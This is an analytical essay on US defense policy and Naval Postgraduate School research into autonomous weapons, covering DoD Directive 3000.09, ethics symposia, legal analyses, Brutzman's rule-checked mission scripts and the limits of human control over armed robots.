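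Other changes made the policy stricter or at least clearer. Reviewers must now check that a weapon keeps its attacks within the area, as well as the time, that its commander intended, and that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The department also clarified that a particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a type of tank does not. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working group, but placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

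By 2023, the department's testing rules covered more than Lucas's scripted machines. In 2012 it told testers to look for new operating states and for changes in how a system moves between states, an approach that suits a finite-state machine. In 2023 it kept those instructions and added others for AI, including a test of whether people can quickly reprogram the software on new data. Before a reviewed weapon enters use, officials must also have a way to detect changes in its surroundings or data that could make it fail.

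The revision also brought back the word Lucas wanted to drop, in listing the five ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. But these principles are duties for the people who build and use the systems, so they fit Goffi's view that only people can be moral agents.

Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the new policy shared many of the old one's shortcomings. It pointed out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of a weapon in cases of urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers. It also called for national laws and a treaty.

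In 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War (formerly called the secretary of defense) 90 days to revise the directive again and required a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in July, so the deadline must have passed by the end of October, but it is unclear whether the department met it. By July a Senate panel had also approved proposed rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

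The definitions are hard to apply because a weapon's category can depend on its orders as much as its hardware. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission on their own, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A military could remove that step without building a new drone.

### The Robo-Ethics events

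On 25 and 26 January 2012, before Goffi and Lucas wrote, CRUSER held a symposium at the Pentagon called "Robo-Ethics: Rhetoric vs. Reality" with the Office of Naval Research and the Navy staff's information office. Englehorn reports that over 100 people attended. The four panels asked whether military robots were a revolution or an evolution, how the law of armed conflict applied to them, how they changed the idea of what is worth killing or dying for, and who deserves praise or blame for what a robot does. The speakers included engineers, historians, Navy lawyers and ethicists.

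The participants' main concerns were how the issues should shape the draft policy on fully autonomous systems, how much budgets would drive decisions, and the difficulty of adding semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons to the options a commander is willing to use. The last concern is about trust as much as ethics, since a commander may not use a lawful weapon if its behavior is hard to predict.

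The organizers had restricted attendance so that people would speak frankly. Most survey respondents found the event worthwhile, but several wanted the next one to include contractors and civilian academics and to use fewer Navy examples. CRUSER planned a repeat in San Diego in May 2013, though it is unclear whether it took place. The series did continue in some form, since the Naval Postgraduate School posted a video titled "Robo Ethics 2014: The Naval Commander's Perspective" in May 2014.

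In April 2015 Raymond Buettner, by then CRUSER's director, led a seminar by video link for NPS, the Naval Academy and junior officers of the Navy's Third Fleet. He asked whether a machine should ever decide to kill, and what "decide" would mean in that case. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Students, Faculty Explore Ethics of Unmanned Combat Systems* (2015) reports his suggestion that the key may be where the human stands in relation to selecting the target and deciding to attack it. That is more useful than asking whether machines really decide anything, because a Harpy can select a radar without deciding in Goffi's moral sense, and the people under attack have the same reason to care who or what selected them whether or not it decided.

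At the same time, diplomats were meeting in Geneva to discuss a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Buettner saw no need for a ban because he thought existing law gave enough protection, and he was thinking partly of Directive 3000.09. He said that no country had declared that it intended to deploy a fully autonomous system that chose whom to kill, and that almost all fully autonomous systems were defensive.

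Buettner also quoted Wayne Hughes, a colleague at NPS, who thought it an error to believe "that we have choice" about developing robots, and he warned that opponents would exploit the technology. That warning undercuts his case against a ban, because a Pentagon directive does not bind opponents, and restraining them is one of the main purposes of a treaty. Buettner could reply that these opponents would not sign a treaty or would break it, but that is a different argument from saying that present rules are enough. The United Nations later hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. In July of that year, Just Security reported that governments had not reached one, partly because they still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

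The newsletter covered the subject again after the seminar, listing an article called "Robot Ethics Part II" first in the contents of its May issue, ahead of that spring's technical meeting (CRUSER, 2015).

### Fletcher and Lesse on law and policy

Later legal work at NPS dealt more with where unmanned systems may go and what rights they have there than with killing. Kristen Fletcher, a researcher who joined the school in 2020, and her colleague Marina Lesse did much of this work in the Energy Academic Group, which studies military energy use.

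CRUSER supported the group's 2021 analysis of US and international law on autonomous systems. DeCocco (2021), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes how the researchers worked out which laws applied to an imaginary Navy underwater vehicle named Luke at each stage of a surveillance mission in US, international and Canadian waters. They then asked what rights the vehicle would have if a foreign country removed it from the water. Much of the law, including the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, is far older than the technology. DeCocco concluded that the old rules may still be suitable but do not add up to a comprehensive approach. Sparrow's question about vessels and weapons has practical consequences here, because a state's rights over a captured robot may depend on the answer.

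CRUSER also funded Fletcher as a co-investigator in 2021 on requirements for teams of people and autonomous machines. *Formation, Implementation, and Verification of Requirements for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Van Bossuyt, Semmens and colleagues, 2021) included ethics, policy and law in the project's scope. The Naval Postgraduate School lists two funded projects with Fletcher for 2022, one of them with Lesse and Eric Hahn, and another by Fletcher and Lesse for 2023. CRUSER therefore funded work on law and policy more steadily in these years than in its first five.

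The Naval Postgraduate School records a talk by Fletcher on the legal aspects of unmanned systems at CRUSER's monthly meeting in March 2021. She and Lesse spoke in June 2023 on governance and policy research, and in April 2024 on using unmanned systems to deal with climate problems. A talk at these meetings is not in itself evidence of funding.

Two related publications may also have had other support. The Energy Academic Group's *Legal Analysis of Ship-Based Uncrewed Aerial Systems (UAS) Operations in the Arctic* counts eight national airspaces and five territorial seas in the region, in addition to high seas and international airspace, and describes most aviation agreements as vague about how they apply to drones. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, wrote that the Navy and the Department of Defense still had to answer pressing legal and policy questions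 about how to design and use unmanned systems.

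## Funded work on human control: mission constraints and human-machine teams

Don Brutzman's FY12 and FY16 grants funded a practical version of the machine George Lucas had recommended in CRUSER News, one that follows closely scripted, lawful orders and makes no moral judgments. Brutzman attaches mission constraints to the orders. These are conditions that must hold before or while the machine acts, such as staying a set distance from other ships. According to Englehorn, Lucas was a co-investigator on the FY12 grant, responsible for reviewing its treatment of ethics. He had urged engineers to stop describing machines as ethical, and the project's title, which begins "Establishing Ethical Constraints on Mission Planning", applies the word to the orders instead.

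### From orders to simulation

In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues described how they organize a robot's software like a submarine crew. The lowest level moves the rudders and sets the engine speed, as enlisted sailors would. The middle level does the work of the watch officers. It follows routes, searches areas and keeps a record of the surroundings, so it is also the first to detect a broken constraint. The top level acts as the captain but is very simple. It starts a goal, waits for the middle level to report the outcome, and looks up which goal comes next. It handles no numbers and does not track time or position continuously.

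The team writes orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a text format that both people and computers can read. AVCL has commands for simple maneuvers, such as changing depth, and twelve kinds of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous and attack. Programmers can translate an AVCL mission into the native commands of different robots, so the method does not depend on one manufacturer's software.

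Commanders can rehearse a mission in the AUV Workbench, an open-source NPS simulator that models the vehicle's physics and shows its progress in three dimensions. With the FY12 grant, the team planned to add constraints to AVCL and the simulator, then compare two or three missions run with and without them. After about two years of design work, Englehorn listed these tasks as still to do.

### A search mission, step by step

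Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012), in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, worked through a mission for an underwater vehicle that searches two areas, takes a sample and meets another vehicle. The table lists the orders they published.

| Goal | After success | After failure | If the ethics check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
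| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Abort |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Abort |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Abort |
| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

In the test, a tester stood in for the vehicle. The program ordered a search of Area A and asked whether ethical execution was possible. If the tester typed "yes", the program told the tester to proceed and then asked whether the search had succeeded. After another "yes", it ordered a sample and asked the same two questions. If the tester reported that the vehicle could not get a sample, the program skipped Areas B and C and ordered the vehicle home.

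Because the mission has no loops, a tester can try every possible run. The program asks up to eight yes-or-no questions: an ethics question for each of the five goals, and a success question for Goals 1, 2 and 5. For Goals 3 and 4, success does not affect what comes next. Eight questions could have 256 sets of answers, but most runs end early, and the authors counted only 19 possible runs. They examined all 19 and agreed that the program applied their constraints correctly.

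The published results suggest that a mistake went unnoticed. Under the written rule, a vehicle that cannot ethically search Area A goes to Goal 4, the rendezvous. In the log of the first run, however, the tester refuses the search of Area A and the program orders a search of Area B. The orders in the table allow 18 different runs, and the reported total of 19 is possible only if a refusal at Area A leads to Area B. The tested program therefore probably differed from the published orders. Brutzman and colleagues reprinted both the rule and the conflicting log in 2013. The error is harmless in an example, but it shows that reviewers must still notice the mistakes that exhaustive testing exposes.

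Rehearsal exposed doubts about the mission itself before launch, when they are easier to resolve. Brutzman and colleagues asked why a vehicle that failed to get a sample in Area A should go home instead of trying Area B, and whether the original orders contained a mistake. They wrote that only a higher authority could answer that.

### What can be a constraint

The question "Ethical execution possible?" is easy to ask a person but hard to ask a robot. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that software could not yet make such judgments as well as people, but they thought that even primitive constraints might be better than none. The team later replaced this general question with six specific conditions for the same mission. Among other things, the vehicle had to know its position accurately enough, keep its safety equipment working, stay either 1,000 meters from shipping lanes or at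 least 20 meters deep, and keep 1,000 meters from any surface vessel it detected.

These are sensible rules, but they concern safety and seamanship more than ethics in war. Such rules suit the method because it requires every constraint to have a definite yes-or-no answer, which can come from a human supervisor, a simulation or the robot's own sensors. The rule of proportionality fits that requirement poorly. Brutzman and colleagues described its considerations as vaguely defined and hard to quantify. An order can require a person to judge whether the likely harm is excessive, but a robot cannot measure this the way it measures its depth.

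In 2013 the team treated a broken constraint as an ordinary failure of the goal, but suggested making it a separate, third outcome. Investigators could then tell from the mission log whether a robot had stopped because it could not do the job or because its orders did not allow it. The team later adopted the third outcome, which also lets a commander plan different responses to a failure and a broken constraint.

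### Checking the orders with an ontology

Under the FY16 grant, the team worked on an ontology for checking missions, which is a machine-readable set of definitions and rules. In the project summary that Englehorn printed, the researchers wrote that military teams "do not need robots that contain embedded philosophy software" but do need reliable partners that stay within their orders and ask for guidance when necessary.

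The ontology has 28 rules. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and no goal may lead back to itself, because a mission with a loop might never end. A vehicle may perform a mission only if it can carry out every goal and test every constraint. A program called a reasoner applies the rules and reports contradictions before a commander approves the orders.

The rule about the vehicle's abilities may be the most useful for human control, because it identifies orders that the vehicle cannot carry out. It was also one of the hardest to implement. In early 2017 the team was still looking for a way to express it fully in the ontology's language, and needed separate software to check for loops.

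The reasoner could not have detected the error in the 2012 test, because a mission that continues to Area B after a refusal is as valid as one that continues to Area C. Only someone who knows what the commander wanted can tell which is right.

### Tests at sea and in simulation

From the 1990s NPS ran the three-level software at sea on two small robot submarines, Phoenix and Aries, and Aries carried out AVCL missions in Monterey Bay. Neither vehicle's missions included ethical constraints. The team tested those with people typing answers, as in the 2012 example, and in computer simulations, including one that the Army and Marine Corps use to study combat. In 2012 Brutzman and colleagues wrote that physical experiments with realistic constraints would eventually be necessary. The simulations show that the top level follows its script, which was never the most doubtful part. They provide less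 evidence about whether a vehicle in murky water can detect that it is about to break a constraint.

A different sponsor, the missile maker Raytheon, paid for the next stage, which Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) reported in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, though they also thanked CRUSER for its recurring support. They developed four test missions of increasing difficulty: rescuing a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates from capturing a merchant ship, and dealing with a hospital ship that appears to be a warship.

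*Sailor Overboard, 8 Phases* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) describes how a single drone or unmanned boat would work alongside the ship's crew to rescue a sailor. The vehicle goes straight to the sailor's last known position and searches if the sailor is not there. One of the eight phases covers unexpected problems, when the vehicle halts and waits for further orders.

Brutzman and colleagues also proposed that robots qualify for missions as sailors do. At the lowest of four levels, a robot could help save lives while working closely with a human commander. At the highest, it could take part in missions involving lethal force where an enemy is trying to deceive it, but a person would have to confirm what it had identified and authorize the force. Brutzman and colleagues did not report that any robot had qualified.

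### When the machine misidentifies what it sees

The ontology checks that a vehicle has a way to test each constraint, but not that the test gives the right answer. A formally valid mission can therefore still end in an attack on the wrong ship. If the orders forbid attacking hospital ships and the software classifies one as a warship, the test will find no violation and the vehicle can sink the ship.

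In the hospital ship mission, which addresses this danger, an enemy causes the ship to emit the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, the defenders immediately send a robot swarm, which mistakenly attacks the hospital ship. Brutzman and colleagues call the result a war crime. In the other version, the orders require human confirmation, which prevents the automatic counterattack.

Human confirmation helps only if the person has better information than the machine or more time to think. An operator who sees the same false signals as the machine, already labeled "warship", may approve the mistake. The paper also recommends encryption and digital signatures so that commanders and robots can verify each other's messages. These measures protect against forged orders, but not against a false signal that a robot records and reports accurately.

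Confirmation also needs a working radio link. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues proposed that a vehicle facing a legal or moral question should either refer it to a commander or abort and return to base. Their example was an enemy submarine that escapes into a protected marine reserve. If the link is down, the vehicle can only abort. This is usually safe for bystanders, but it means an enemy could stop a mission by jamming the link.

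Brutzman argues more broadly that authority and responsibility stay with people. Critics had objected that nobody would be accountable if a fully autonomous weapon mistook its target. Brutzman and colleagues answered that their vehicles were only semi-autonomous and that few civilians were underwater to be harmed. The point about civilians does not extend to hospital ships or pirates on the surface. Under their scheme, the senior specialist who approves the orders is responsible for errors in them, and the commander who deploys an armed robot is liable for what it does, just as naval commanders have long been responsible for distant ships they could not contact.

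This makes it clearer who must answer for a mistake, which Lucas did not do in the newsletter, but it does not make mistakes less likely. It also leaves a problem of fairness. The team holds that people can be responsible only for results they could reasonably have foreseen, yet it also holds commanders liable for unforeseen ones. A commander may know that sensors sometimes fail but be unable to predict that one will fail on a particular hospital ship.

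In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the team says its long-term aim is to demonstrate that no technological limitation prevents people from applying to robots the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans. This aim is too ambitious. The team has shown that people can write such constraints down and check them for contradictions, but whether a robot can obey them depends on how well it recognizes its surroundings, which an ontology cannot improve.

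### Human-machine teams

In Brutzman's ontology, whether a robot can carry out a goal is settled before launch. Research on human-machine teaming also covers the people, who may trust a machine too much or too little and whose trust may change after it fails.

According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Lieutenant Tiffany Clark spoke on "Integrity-Based Trust Violations within Human-Machine Teaming" at CRUSER's monthly meeting in June 2018. Researchers on trust distinguish failures of integrity, such as breaking a promise, from failures of ability. For example, a drone that loses sight of a swimmer because its camera breaks has failed in ability, while one that can see the swimmer but flies home anyway seems to have failed in integrity.

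Mission constraints could give the same impression. If a drone follows its orders and abandons a search because its navigation is no longer accurate enough, a crew that has not seen those orders may feel betrayed and be slower to rely on it next time. The people working beside a robot therefore need to know its constraints as well as the commander who approved them does. It is unclear whether CRUSER funded Clark's research or only hosted her talk.

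CRUSER funded Douglas Van Bossuyt, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) who works on requirements for teams of people and autonomous machines. NPS lists a 2019 grant to Van Bossuyt with Bryan Mesmer and Kristin Weger of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, and a 2020 grant to Van Bossuyt and Robert Semmens of NPS. Mesmer is an engineer, and Weger works in a psychology department. At CRUSER's August 2021 meeting, the four spoke about how to write requirements for such teams, get people to adopt them and verify that they work.

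An engineering requirement is a testable statement of what a system must do. Requirements for a team are harder to test than requirements for a machine. Engineers can check on a bench whether a robot reports an approaching boat within five seconds, but they need operators, realistic distractions and repeated trials to find out whether an operator understands the report in time to stop the robot. Most of Brutzman's constraints are requirements for the machine alone, so a robot could meet them all and still be part of a team that performs badly.

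In FY16 CRUSER also funded Mark Nissen's project on command and control for teams of autonomous systems and people. Semmens and Van Bossuyt shared a 2022 grant with Kristen Fletcher and Britta Hale, a computer scientist. The Naval Postgraduate School's list for 2021 has exactly the same names as its 2017 list, so it is a poor guide to what CRUSER funded in 2021.

CRUSER also hosted talks on the subject. At a July 2021 meeting, Brutzman spoke on ethical control and Semmens spoke on developing tactical judgment in a human-robot team. In August 2023, Lieutenant Colonel Scott Humr, a doctoral student, discussed how people's trust changes over time when AI supports their decisions. His topic is relevant to the hospital ship mission, where an operator who has seen the machine identify a hundred ships correctly may not look closely at the next one.

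### Generative planning and exceptions

Two of CRUSER's 2024 grants concern situations that a fixed script may not cover. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Douglas Horner, Geoffrey Xie and Ruriko Yoshida received one for "Generative AI for Temporal Policy Planning for Robotic Collaborative Control", which aimed to use generative AI to plan how several robots work together. In robotics, a policy is a rule that selects an action for each situation, and "temporal" suggests that the order or timing of actions matters. Mollie McGuire and Aurelio Monarrez received the other grant for "Onboard Autonomy for Exception Handling in UxS Operations", which aimed to let a vehicle deal with unexpected problems itself.

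Both teams had worked together under earlier CRUSER grants in 2020, 2022 and 2023. In November 2020 Horner spoke on encoding a commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, which matters when the order no longer fits the situation. In September 2023 Yoshida spoke on using random routes to deceive an enemy.

Brutzman's team had argued against using AI at the top level of control. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues described AI-based robot ethics as possibly "speculative, futuristic, and operationally ambiguous". The first two adjectives are now dated, but the team's other argument has held up better: if a program works out new actions for itself, a commander cannot examine every possible run beforehand and so cannot fairly take responsibility for them all. The team accepted AI at the middle level because every goal there ends in success, failure or a broken constraint, and the script has a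 response to each.

The method could therefore use a learned planner in some roles. The planner could draft a mission before launch, since the ontology applies the same rules to orders written by a person or a program. A commander could then rehearse and approve the draft. The planner could also choose a route within a single goal, even a random route, as long as separate software monitored the constraints and stopped the vehicle when time ran out.

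The method fits less well if the planner changes the goals during a mission. An onboard reasoner could check the new plan for contradictions, but the commander would not have rehearsed it. Rehearsal is also harder with several robots. A commander might review the 18 runs of the search mission in the table by hand, but two vehicles carrying it out independently could produce 324 combinations, not counting differences in which vehicle finishes a goal first. A commander could not review every combination for a large group by hand.

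Exception handling raises the same issue on a smaller scale. In the sailor overboard mission, a vehicle that has an unexpected problem stops and waits for orders. This is of little use if the vehicle has lost its radio or is an aircraft that cannot hover. McGuire and Monarrez's software could instead choose among responses that a commander had already approved, which would add branches to the script that people could still rehearse. But if the software generated a new response, the commander would be responsible for a decision that nobody had reviewed.
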